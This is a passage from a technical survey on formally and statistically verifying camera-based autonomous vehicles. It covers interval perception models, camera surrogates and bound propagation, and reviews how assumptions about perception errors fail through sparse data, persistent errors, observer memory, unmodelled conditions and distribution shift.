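The detection rate still varies within a distance bin, and a single measured rate hides both this variation and the sampling error. If the resulting chain overstates the detector's performance, the engineer may approve an unsafe car. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each rate with an interval that should contain the true rate at every distance in the bin.

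1. They divide the distances into bins and count how often the detector finds the obstacle in each.
2. For each bin they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution and never covers the true rate less often than promised. To be 95 per cent confident about 40 bins at once, they divide the permitted 5 per cent error among the bins and compute each interval at 99.875 per cent confidence.
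3. They fit a smooth S-shaped curve, a logistic regression, to the whole data set. The difference between its highest and lowest values within a bin estimates how much the detection rate changes there. They extend the interval by this amount at both ends.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, a Markov model with intervals in place of fixed probabilities. PRISM computes the lowest and highest possible probability of safety for this model.

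Steps 2 and 3 have competing requirements. One of the experiments uses a simulated detector whose success rate at distance x metres is 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))). The rate falls from 62 per cent at 30 metres to 38 per cent at 40 metres. Suppose 1,000 images are spread evenly over this range. The table gives approximate margins on each side for a bin centred on 35 metres, at 95 per cent confidence for that bin alone.

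| Bin width | Images in the bin | Sampling margin (points) | Margin for change within the bin (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 3.1 | 24.5 | 27.6 |
| 1 m | 100 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| 0.25 m | 25 | 19.6 | 0.6 | 20.2 |

Wide bins hide too much change, and very narrow ones contain too few images. Additional data allow narrower bins without larger sampling margins.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, where a car using the detector YOLO11 had to brake for a stationary red Toyota. To measure the detection rates, they drove towards the Toyota 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 data points. They then ran the car with automatic braking another 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed in 330 of these runs, which puts the true crash probability between 62 and 70 per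 cent with 95 per cent confidence.

The intervals from the full method contained this whole range for every bin width. Without step 3, they did so only for small bins. A model that used the measured rates directly, as Badithela and colleagues do, did not contain the true value at any bin width. Using the fitted curve's confidence intervals failed for small bins, because those intervals are reliable only if the true rates follow the curve.

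Safe intervals can be too wide to be useful, and large bins make the bounds quite loose. In the simulated-detector experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues found that extending the intervals by only 70 per cent of the amount in step 3 still captured the true safety probability. An engineer could use this smaller extension, but the proof would no longer apply.

The proof assumes that the detection rate changes within a bin by no more than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their experiments and leave a theoretical study for later. Because the curve can only rise or fall steadily, it would show no dip if a reflection hid the obstacle between 30 and 32 metres, and a wide bin might miss the worst rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval also requires independent images. The constant-speed runs yielded about 360 images each, or one every 60 centimetres, and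 neighbouring images of the same parked car are far from independent. The sampling margins are therefore probably too small, even though the extra width from step 3 was enough to cover the error in this test.

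## Checking the perception network with a model of the camera

Testing a perception network on sampled images can show how often it goes wrong, but not what it does with every other image. An engineer can try to cover the remaining images by replacing the camera with a camera surrogate, a model that computes an image from the vehicle's state. The surrogate and the perception network together form one function. Its input is only a few numbers, made up of the state s and a vector z for any variation the model allows at a fixed state, such as scene brightness. A verification tool can bound the output of this function for every state in a region and every allowed z at once. If all estimates within these bounds lie inside the perception contract, the modelled observer conforms to the contract throughout the region.

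Without a camera model, the tool would have to take a set of images as input, usually all images within a small pixel distance of some photograph. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. A pixel distance large enough to include that change would also include countless images that no camera produces, and the bounds would be useless.

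### Bounding a network for a whole region of states

Bound propagation computes limits on every intermediate value in a network, layer by layer. In a made-up example, a camera has one pixel, whose reading p equals the vehicle's offset s, and the network has one neuron, ŝ = max(0, p). This function, called a ReLU, is common in neural networks. The offset lies between −1 and 2 metres, and we want to bound the error ŝ − s.

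The simplest method, the interval method, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here p lies between −1 and 2, so ŝ lies between 0 and 2, and the error lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − (−1) = 3. These limits are valid but far too wide. The true error is zero when the vehicle is right of the centre and −s when it is left of it, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The limits are too wide because the interval method combines the lowest estimate with the highest offset, although the two never occur together.

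A better method encloses the neuron between two straight lines, which keep the connection to s:

p ≤ max(0, p) ≤ (2/3)(p + 1).

The upper line joins the neuron's values at the two ends of the range. Substituting s for p and subtracting s gives an error between 0 and 2/3 − s/3. This upper limit peaks at 1, when s = −1, so the linear bounds are exact here. CROWN, the tool used to check the Lyapunov contracts for the landing aircraft, computes such bounds.

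In a network with thousands of neurons, the gaps between the lines add up. The tool can then split the region of states and repeat the calculation on each part, where the lines fit more closely. This is practical because the regions have only a few dimensions, whereas a set of images would have to be split along thousands of pixels.

### Cameras described by geometry

The most trustworthy surrogates come from optics. A pinhole camera maps a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead to the image column

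column = f · X / Z + w/2,

where f is the focal length in pixels and w is the width of the image. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use a camera with a focal length of about 533 pixels and an image 640 pixels wide. With this camera, a road marking 2 metres to the right and 10 metres ahead appears at column 427. If the vehicle moves 0.3 metres to the right, the marking appears at column 411.

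The model must also decide which pixels lie inside the marking's outline. A pixel is inside a convex polygon if it is on the same side of every edge. The sign of a cross product cᵢ of the coordinates shows which side of edge i the pixel is on, and all the signs agree exactly when Σ|cᵢ| = |Σcᵢ|. Since |c| = max(0, c) + max(0, −c), ReLU neurons can carry out the test. The whole camera model is therefore a kind of network that needs no training, because its weights come from the focal length and the corners of the marking.

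NNLander-VeriF, a framework by Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), applies this idea to an aircraft that lands by camera. It rewrites the pinhole camera model as a neural network and joins it to the landing controller, so a network verifier can check the two as a single network. The bounds are rigorous for a continuous range of camera positions, but Estornell and colleagues note that they cover only one kind of change to the image, a rotation combined with a shift.

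*Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb et al., 2023) divides space into regions within which the camera produces exactly the same image from every position. Such regions exist because an image has a finite number of pixels. In the road example, the edge of the marking moves to the next pixel column only after the vehicle has moved about 1.9 centimetres sideways. The controller always gives the same command within a region, so a single evaluation of the network covers every position in it. The method is difficult to apply because there are so many regions. Every edge in the scene adds boundaries, and every further dimension of movement multiplies the number of regions.

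An interval image covers many such regions by giving each pixel a lowest and a highest brightness. If the car moves over a range of 10 centimetres, the edge of the marking sweeps across about five columns. The interval image lets the pixels in these columns take any brightness from black to white and fixes the rest. This takes little computation, but it includes images that the camera cannot produce. In each row, five free pixels can form 32 patterns of black and white, but a clean edge can produce only six of them. The network's output must then stay within limits for the other 26 as well.

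Estornell and colleagues avoid some of this looseness by bounding each pixel with a linear function of the movement. They divide the scene into objects, each with a mask marking its pixels, and let each object move in its own way. In Acrobot, a standard control problem with two linked arms, the image of the first arm rotates by the first joint's angle, while the image of the second arm both rotates and shifts with the end of the first. A tool called DeepG computes linear bounds for each object's pixels, and a modified version of CROWN combines them into bounds for the whole image and propagates these through the controller.

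Bounding the images for one time step took between 0.12 seconds, for a pendulum at 10 by 10 pixels, and 26.2 seconds, for Acrobot at 100 by 100. The controllers were six-layer networks. The resulting sets of reachable states were useful for several steps ahead but widened with time, most of all for Acrobot's second arm. Bounds tended to be looser for larger images. Each image size had its own controller, however, so the controller's behaviour might be the cause.

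All of these models need a scene that somebody can describe as a collection of shapes, which is possible for painted runway markings but not for a city street.

### A pose estimator with a computed error bound

Verification tools usually take a finished network, but Santa Cruz and colleagues use their geometric camera to train one. The network looks at a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign, and estimates the camera's pose, meaning its position and its three angles relative to the object. The geometric camera draws the training images. It also draws an image for every pose on a fine grid, and the network's largest error on this grid is ε. The following formula is meant to bound the error for all poses in the region, including those between the grid points:

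error ≤ (δ + η)(L_camera · L_network + 1) + ε.

Here η is the grid step and δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L_camera limits how much the image can change per unit of movement, and L_network limits how much the estimate can change per unit of change in the image. The error at any pose is at most the error at a nearby grid point plus the most the error can change between the two poses.

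| | Slow-vehicle sign | Runway markings, scaled to 0.3 by 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the object | 0.35 to 1.5 m | 1.2 to 4 m |
| Poses on the grid | 1.58 million | 5.83 million |
| Largest position error on the grid | 375 mm | 1,963 mm |
| Certified position error | 434 mm | 2,033 mm |
| Certified angle error | 21.8° | 31.5° |

A certified error suits a two-part proof because the engineer can compare it directly with the error that the controller tolerates. But these bounds are large. The lane-keeping car tolerates a uniform error of 0.3 metres, so it could not use an estimator with a bound of 0.434 metres. Nearly all of the bound comes from the network's own worst error, and the margin for poses between the grid points adds only 58 to 70 millimetres.

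That margin depends on setting L_camera to 1, which can't be right. The model's pixels are either black or white, so as the camera moves, a pixel stays the same for a while and then flips completely. No finite constant limits the change per unit of movement. If the constant were 1, images from two poses less than one unit apart would differ by less than one pixel, so they would be identical. A chain of such small steps would then make every image in the region identical, and no network could estimate anything from them.

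The value of δ has a similar problem. Santa Cruz and colleagues set it to zero because no two grid poses produced the same image. But they also explain that slightly different poses must sometimes produce the same image, so the true δ is above zero. The accuracy tests on synthetic images cannot determine the true value, because their poses also come from the grid.

A real proof would need a limit on the number of pixels that can flip between neighbouring poses, but it would probably not raise the certified error much. At a distance of 1 metre, moving the camera 50 millimetres sideways shifts the sign by about 27 pixels and flips very roughly 10,000 pixels. The formula measures distance as the square root of the number of flipped pixels, so the change is 100 instead of the assumed 50. For the sign, L_network is only 0.165, so the corresponding term grows from about 8 to 17 millimetres. It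 would be larger at close range.

Santa Cruz and colleagues also compare their network with classical methods, which find the object's corners and calculate its pose from them. On the sign, the best classical pipeline had a median position error of 3.7 millimetres, compared with 57.3 for the network. But the worst error matters more than the typical one for a safety proof, and the pipeline's angle was sometimes wrong by up to 66 degrees because the sign looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. The network's angle was never wrong by more than 11.5 degrees. The network also returned an answer for every pose, while the pipeline returned a usable one for only 84 per cent of them.

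For scenes with other objects in view, the method divides the poses into cells and, for each cell, blanks out every pixel where the target could not appear from any pose in that cell. In a test with a real camera, 27 cells covered the scaled runway markings. Running the network on all 27 versions of an image takes about 4 milliseconds, because the computationally demanding geometric model is needed only in advance.

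### A learned camera for the taxiing aircraft

When the geometry is too hard to write down, a neural network can learn to generate the images. *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2022) did this for a taxiing aircraft with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has two networks trained against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator received the aircraft's cross-track and heading errors, along with two random numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8. The random numbers produced the differences between images taken in the same state.

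In the set-up described in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), a flight simulator supplied the training images, which were reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A small version of TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from these images, and the controller steers in proportion to both estimates. The aircraft may start up to 10 metres from the centre line and up to 10 degrees off its direction, and must stay on the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the line. Because the original generator was too hard to verify, Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network with 232,000 parameters to imitate it. They then divided the starting states into a 128 by 128 grid and used standard verification tools on the combined network.

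Unlike the generator's training, verification has to cover every pair of random numbers in the allowed square at every step, so it doesn't take into account how likely each pair is. It is also unclear whether a given pair corresponds to anything specific, such as a patch of worn concrete.

### Keeping the parts of the loop together

The bounds for each step are the starting point for the next. In the lane-keeping example, without wind and with perfect estimates, s′ = s − 0.5ŝ and ŝ = s, so the offset halves at every step. The car starts within 0.9 metres of the centre. If the tool bounds the estimate separately, however, it uses only the fact that s and ŝ each lie between −0.9 and 0.9, and computes that s′ lies between −1.35 and 1.35. After another step the limit grows to about 2 metres.

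Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling*, put the vehicle's equations into the same computation as the generator and the controller. For the lane-keeping car, the tool would then treat s − 0.5s as 0.5s and find the correct limit of 0.45 metres. Unrolling extends this over time by joining several copies of the loop and bounding them in a single calculation. This also preserves the connections between steps, but it makes the computation much larger.

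In their hardest test, a car must brake for a stationary obstacle, starting up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. A network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a second network turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking command 20 times per second. A grid divides the starting states into 10,000 cells. Akinwande and colleagues later combined bound propagation with several other techniques on the same problem.

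| Surrogate | Verification by | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The number of cells with a crash is high mainly because many starting states are too close to the obstacle for the car to stop in time. At full braking the modelled car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so from a speed v it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. About 31.5 per cent of the starting states are closer to the obstacle than that, and no controller could prevent a crash from them. The count also includes every cell in which even one state leads to a crash.

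The technique that decided the most cells, 3,774 of the 6,536, carries the bounds forward from the start to some intermediate time, then works backward from the crash to find all states that could still lead to it. If the two sets do not overlap, the cell is safe. Unrolling decided only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why it helped so little. The cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided took nearly all of the 1,043 hours.

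### Dropping the random numbers or giving them a meaning

The GAN's random numbers make verification harder and don't correspond to any definite conditions. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* therefore removes them, using a surrogate that generates exactly one image for each state. For ten small sets of starting states in a simulated braking task, the range the tool computed for the safety margin was on average 1.83 metres wide with a GAN and 0.48 metres wide with the deterministic model. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the GAN's range was 69 times as wide as the deterministic model's.

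Some of this gain in tightness comes from proving less. In a model with one image per state, the light, the weather and the road surface never vary independently of the vehicle's position, so the proof leaves out the variation that makes real images difficult. In the terms of a perception contract, the set E of environment conditions has only one member.

Akinwande and colleagues keep the variation but tie each entry of z to a physical quantity with a known range, such as the lighting. The state determines the shapes in the image, while z brightens, darkens or shifts whole layers of it. A proof for all z in these ranges therefore covers conditions that an engineer can name. It even covers light that changes arbitrarily from one image to the next, which is harsher than the conditions on an ordinary drive. But a change that affects only part of the scene, such as a shadow moving across the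 road, is probably hard to represent this way.

Akinwande and colleagues' model for colour images has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN it replaces, and trains in under a minute. The verification problem with the colour GAN did not fit in the memory of a large graphics processor. With the new model, the procedure decided 82 per cent of the cells, proving 47 per cent safe and finding a crash in 35 per cent. All but three of the undecided cells were still to be analysed, and the researchers estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

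The choice of perception network also affects what can be proved. The colour result uses a convolutional network, which processes the image in small overlapping patches. The original benchmark uses attention, which lets every part of the image influence every other part. Verification tools still give poor bounds for attention.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe in about 10 GPU-hours | Mean distance error |
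|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The most accurate of the three is by far the hardest to verify. The convolutional network is quicker to verify, but its distance errors are more than twice as large.

### Controllers that go straight from image to command

A controller that turns images directly into commands produces no estimate ŝ whose error could be bounded. The tool can still use a camera surrogate to bound the command instead, but the requirement must then be a condition on commands. For example, the lane-keeping car stays in its lane if the controller moves it by an amount u with s − 0.6 ≤ u ≤ s + 0.6. For the taxiing aircraft, the table of permitted commands could serve as this condition.

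All four systems in *Action-Guided Reachability* have controllers of this kind. Its braking car starts 6 to 8 metres behind a stopped vehicle at 6 to 6.4 metres per second. Within 2 seconds it must come to within 3.5 metres of the vehicle without hitting it. Four ways of bounding the combined surrogate and controller gave very different results on ten small sets of starting states:

| Bounding method | Mean width of the range for the safety margin | Time per set |
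|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 1.96 m | 0.13 s |
| Linear bounds, fast version | 0.62 m | 1.85 s |
| Linear bounds, full version (CROWN) | 0.23 m | 98 s |
| Star sets (StarV) | 0.21 m | 149 s |

Certifying the full range of starting states takes thousands of such calculations, so the fast linear version is more practical. Most of the looseness comes from the images. For sets 10 per cent as wide as the full range, the surrogate and the controller network accounted for 83 to 96 per cent of the excess width, depending on the task, and the equations of motion accounted for the rest.

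*Action-Guided Reachability* therefore splits a set that is still undecided by simulating one run from the middle of each candidate half and choosing the cut for which the commands in the two runs differ most. In the braking task, which also allows for uncertain brakes, this rule certified 44 per cent of the starting states as either safe or unsafe within 800 seconds. Halving every dimension with the same bounds certified 13 per cent. On the three simpler tasks, the rule certified between 92 and 99 per cent.

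Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, check a random sample of 2,000 starting states rather than all of them. For each state, they try to verify that the system is safe for every image a GAN can produce from it. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower limit on the share of all starting states that are safe for every such image. If they verified all 2,000, that share would be at least 97 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

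Ma and colleagues also train the controller to be easier to verify. They start with a controller that already drives well, penalize wide computed bounds on the vehicle's sideways distance, and train more on the starting states where verification is hardest. For an aircraft taxiing, a car following a lane and a one-tenth-scale model car, the resulting controllers had higher guaranteed shares than those from three earlier training methods. The images had only 8 by 16 grey pixels, and the researchers leave higher resolution to future work.

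### Which images the proof covers

Each of these proofs covers only the images that the surrogate can produce, so the bounds may not hold for a real image showing something that the surrogate cannot produce. For example, Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000 cells for the braking car's grey GAN, but the GAN's images reproduce the average brightness of the scene and lose most of its structure. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, they score 0.449 against held-out simulator images, while the colour world model scores 0.823.

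A safety proof needs the set of generated images to contain the real ones. Two measures from work on generative models, recall and precision, help to describe this. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to some image the surrogate can produce, and precision is the share of generated images that lie close to a real one. For example, a generator that produces perfect images of a sunny runway and nothing else has high precision and low recall. Low precision makes the tool consider images that never occur, which loosens the bounds but leaves the proof valid. Low recall is dangerous because the proof leaves out images that do occur.

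High recall on a test set is not enough. At 20 images per second, a recall of 95 per cent leaves about one image per second without a match. Ordinary recall also counts matches with images generated for any state. If a real image taken 3 metres from the centre line resembles only images generated for 1 metre, it counts as covered, but the tool has checked the network's response against the wrong position.

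Ma and colleagues state the requirement for a proof: for every state s and every environment condition e, there must be some z for which the generated image for s differs from the real one by at most ε. This amounts to complete recall at distance ε, with every match in the correct state. The tool can then add a margin of ε to each generated image, and the proof carries over to the real camera. The composition rule applies here again, but the controller and the surrogate are now on one side and the assumption is about the camera alone. They do not report a measured ε. They expect the requirement to hold if the generator is expressive enough and has enough training data, but it could fail for a single environment condition that the data did not include.

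It is tempting to use the surrogate's average image error as ε, but an average can hide a large local mistake. *Action-Guided Reachability* uses images of 96 by 96 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. A mean squared error of 0.0023 sounds tiny, but it is the same as about 21 of the 9,216 pixels being completely wrong and all the others perfect. That is enough to erase a small object, and the controller may depend on precisely that object. One of the tasks, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, shows the effect:

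| Surrogate | Mean squared image error | Mean error in the command (range −1 to 1) | Deviation from the real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.0480 | 0.311 | 3.52% |
| Deterministic, trained on images only | 0.0023 | 0.248 | 3.05% |
| Deterministic, trained on images and commands | 0.0029 | 0.018 | 0.07% |

Training on images alone cut the image error to about a twentieth of the GAN's but hardly improved the commands. The third model's images are slightly worse than the second's, but its command error is more than 13 times smaller. Its training penalized differences between the controller's responses to the generated and real images, and gave more weight to the pixels that influence the controller. However, such a surrogate suits only one controller. With a very large penalty, the images became several times worse while the commands stayed accurate, so the surrogate could be badly wrong for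 a new controller that relies on other parts of the scene.

The command error is a better measure than the image error because it concerns what the vehicle does, but it is still an average over test images. The proof needs a bound that holds in the worst state and condition. *Action-Guided Reachability* leaves a formal link between the model and the camera to future work and suggests a statistical bound on how far real and modelled runs diverge. Akinwande and colleagues also have no formal guarantee that relates their surrogate to the camera, and their tests used a simulated camera.

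## How assumptions about perception fail

When a verified vehicle fails because of its perception, it is usually because the observer did not satisfy the assumption. Engineers mostly rely on test images to conclude that an observer satisfies the assumption, and they can be wrong even if they count the observer's errors on those images correctly.

### Too few images

Suppose an engineer checks 1,000 independent images against a perception contract and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p per frame, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to about 5 per cent at p = 0.003, so the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.3 per cent. A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 600 a minute, so a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean an average of 1.8 violations a minute.

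For any large number n of clean images, the limit is about 3/n:

| Independent images without a violation | Upper limit per frame (95% confidence) | Expected violations per hour at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 108 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 11 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1.1 |

The true violation rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show this. Conformance requires zero violations, and no number of images without a violation can establish that.

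The upper limit on an error rate rises when one claim covers many error rates, as with the 160 cells of the lane-keeping contract. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) requires the confidence intervals for every pair of true and estimated states to all hold at once. The taxiing aircraft has 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs. If an error never occurred in 1,000 images of its true state, covering all 225 pairs raises the limit on its rate from 0.3 to 0.84 per cent.

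Besides collecting more images, the engineer can try to prove that the vehicle survives occasional violations of the assumption. The proof depends on how the violations are spread over time.

### Errors that last

Suppose a car's network returns a dangerous estimate in 5 per cent of frames, and the car leaves its lane after five such frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that any given five consecutive frames are all wrong is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If instead an error continues into the next frame with probability 0.9, that probability is 0.05 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.033, which is about 100,000 times as high.

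The overall error rate can be the same in both cases. In the second case, errors end in 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 per cent of frames, so they must also begin in 0.5 per cent. This happens if a correct frame is followed by a wrong one with probability 0.005 / 0.95 = 0.0053. On average, 10,000 frames with the car in the same true state then look like this:

| | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
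| Correct estimates | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Wrong estimates | 500 | 500 |
| Separate runs of errors | 475 | 50 |
| Average length of a run (frames) | 1.05 | 10 |
| Runs of five or more | 0.003 | 33 |

A confusion matrix contains only the first two rows, so it is identical for the two networks. Its counts are correct, but the second network violates the Markov chain's assumption that each estimate is an independent draw from the matrix row for the current state.

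In a closed-loop car-following simulation, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle ahead more often stopped helping once the detection rate passed about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect on collisions.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues simulated a car crossing a street where five other vehicles had the right of way. They altered the data that perception passed to the controller, for instance by hiding a vehicle or adding a delay. Across 18,356 runs, these errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. In half of the altered set-ups, the simulator drew at random in every 14.5-millisecond cycle whether to inject the error. In the other half, it drew once per run and kept the result. With the probability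 set at 10 per cent, about a tenth of all cycles are wrong either way, but drawing every cycle scatters the errors over all the runs, while drawing once per run concentrates them in about one run in ten. Judging by the published test statistics, the two patterns led to different collision rates. Adding one parameter to distinguish them raises the likelihood-ratio statistic from 126.7 to 148.6, far more than chance would explain.

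Persistent errors are less harmful than independent ones when a single error is enough to cause failure, but more harmful when failure takes several errors. The fast car approaching a pedestrian needed an acceptable label at each of ten steps to stop, and with independent errors it stopped in only 9 per cent of runs. If the classifier assigned one label and kept it for the whole approach, the car would stop in 67 per cent of runs.

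A constant bias is the most persistent kind of error. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats bounded bias separately from measurement noise and from errors that jump at random. Without wind, the earlier lane-keeping car's offset s follows s′ = 0.5s − 0.5e, where e is the estimation error. If e is always 0.3 metres, the car settles 0.3 metres from the centre. If e is independent, zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the car's offset has a standard deviation of only 0.17 metres. The root-mean-square error of the estimates is the same in both cases.

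Engineers can detect persistent errors only if the images are still in their original order. They can then measure how often one error follows another and add "the last estimate was wrong" to the state of the Markov chain. This takes a lot of data. For the persistent errors above, the correlation ρ between neighbouring frames is about 0.895, which multiplies the variance of the measured error rate by (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) ≈ 18. So 10,000 consecutive frames measure the error rate only about as precisely as 560 independent ones.

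The assumption can also limit errors over time without using probabilities. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) cites a proof by Yang and Ozay that holds if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. For the car above, a suitable condition would be that at most four of any five consecutive frames are wrong.

### Observers with memory

Many observers, including the racing drone's, use earlier images as well as the current one. They smooth their estimates, track an object from frame to frame, or report an obstacle only after several detections. Their output is ŝ = h(o, m), where m is the information they have stored, but perception contracts and confusion matrices leave out m.

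Using memory of earlier frames removes isolated errors but does little about persistent ones. Suppose an observer takes a majority vote over the last five frames, with errors occurring as in the example above. The vote reduces the error rate from 5 per cent to 0.12 per cent if errors are independent, but only to 4.9 per cent if they are persistent. An engineer who predicts the effect of the vote from a confusion matrix would therefore expect far more improvement than the vote provides when errors persist.

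Smoothing can also introduce errors that are absent from the network's reading of any single image. Suppose each new estimate is 80 per cent of the previous estimate plus 20 per cent of the network's current reading. If the car drifts sideways by 0.1 metres per frame, the estimate trails the true offset by 0.4 metres, even when every reading is exact. At the edge of its lane, the lane-keeping car can tolerate an underestimate of only 0.3 metres, so the observer would violate the contract even though the network would pass every image test.

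A Bayesian filter stores a probability for each possible state and updates it with each new estimate. If a filter decides between two states and assumes that each estimate has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then each wrong estimate multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong state by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Five in a row multiply them by about 2.5 million, although all five may come from the same reflection on the road and provide little more evidence than one.

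Scarbro and Mangal make their filter more cautious by letting each error rate take any value in its confidence interval, with a new value at each step. This protects against poorly measured rates, but not against errors that strongly tend to persist from one step to the next. For example, if the chance of an error is 90 per cent just after another error, an interval of 4 to 6 per cent doesn't include that rate.

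To detect effects of memory, engineers can show the observer the same image after different image sequences and compare the estimates. If the estimates differ, they have to test the whole observer on sequences and include its memory, m, in the model's state. Even a small memory requires much more test data. If the taxiing aircraft's observer remembered only its previous estimate, the confusion matrix would need 15 × 15 = 225 rows, and the 11,108 test images would average about 49 per row.

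### Conditions missing from the model

Perception errors often persist because the conditions that cause them persist. Low sun can shine into the lens for minutes, and worn markings can continue for a kilometre. A probabilistic model that draws a new environment condition e for every frame averages over these stretches.

For example, suppose a network is wrong in 0.5 per cent of frames in normal light and 45.5 per cent in glare, with errors independent within each drive. If a tenth of drives take place in glare, the overall error rate is again 5 per cent. During a drive in glare, the probability that five given frames in a row are all wrong is 0.455⁵, or about 2 per cent. Averaged over all drives, the probability is 0.2 per cent, about 6,000 times the value calculated from the overall rate alone (0.05⁵). The model fails even though the errors are independent once we know the light.

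*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* explicitly assumes that the environment condition and the discrete state determine the distribution of estimates. It verifies the system separately in each scenario, such as bright or dark, then uses a proof rule to bound the probability of failure for any sequence of scenarios, as a function of the sequence's length. Engineers needn't predict when the light will change, but they still have to list the scenarios. The method also treats changes as jumps from one scenario to another, and leaves gradual changes such as dusk to future work.

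The discrete state can itself hide differences that affect perception, as a wide distance bin does for an obstacle detector. In the three-band taxiing model, an aircraft 3 metres to the right of the line and one 7.5 metres to the right are in the same band, although their camera images are quite different.

*The missing link* (2021) builds a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, around this link between conditions and sequences. In its example, a car repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, so it gets the vehicle's speed wrong and turns left in front of it. The safety case bounds the probability of such a sequence of errors using the probabilities of errors in single frames. It uses a different formula for each condition, because a condition such as rain can cause all the errors in a sequence.

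Shared causes of error also weaken the case for redundant sensors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that a system combining several sensors rarely misses a danger, provided that the sensors' errors are approximately independent. Suppose two sensors each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss it once in a million times. But if all the misses occur in heavy rain, which falls 1 per cent of the time and makes each sensor independently miss one obstacle in ten, both miss it once in 10,000 times, even though each sensor's overall miss rate is still one in 1,000.

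Engineers can test a suspected condition by splitting the labelled images by that condition and comparing error rates. If errors cluster within drives and no recorded condition explains it, the model is missing something. Once engineers identify the condition, they can give it its own rows in the confusion matrix, exclude it from the operational design domain, or use the error rates from the worst condition throughout.

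### Mistakes that change what the camera sees

The vehicle's movements determine which images it gets next. TaxiNet recognises the outer bands far less reliably than the centre, so a wrong estimate that steers the aircraft outwards makes the next estimate more likely to be wrong too.

For example, a network might be wrong in 1 per cent of frames near the centre of a lane and 40 per cent near the edge. If a careful driver spends 1 per cent of the time near the edge during data collection, the measured error rate is 1.4 per cent. If the automatic controller then spends 10 per cent of the time there, the error rate rises to 4.9 per cent, even though the network, road and weather are unchanged.

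*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) showed this effect in simulated robot navigation. Raising one weight in the planner's cost function from 1 to 10 took the robot to states less like those used to calibrate its perception. Misdetections rose from 54 to 64 per cent with the same calibration. Even so, collisions fell from 14 to 2 per cent. The paper's own calibration method, which is meant to work with any planner, had misdetection rates of 0 and 2 per cent and no collisions.

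Scarbro and Mangal separate this kind of shift from changes in the error rates for a given state. A new controller that visits some states more often does not change the error rates for each state, as in a confusion matrix. But it can invalidate the guarantee of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set an error margin, because that guarantee requires the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability.

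Separate error rates for each state give less protection when the states are coarse. If the old controller kept the aircraft near the inner edge of a band and the new one lets it drift towards the outer edge, the error rate for that band changes, even though it was supposed to be fixed.

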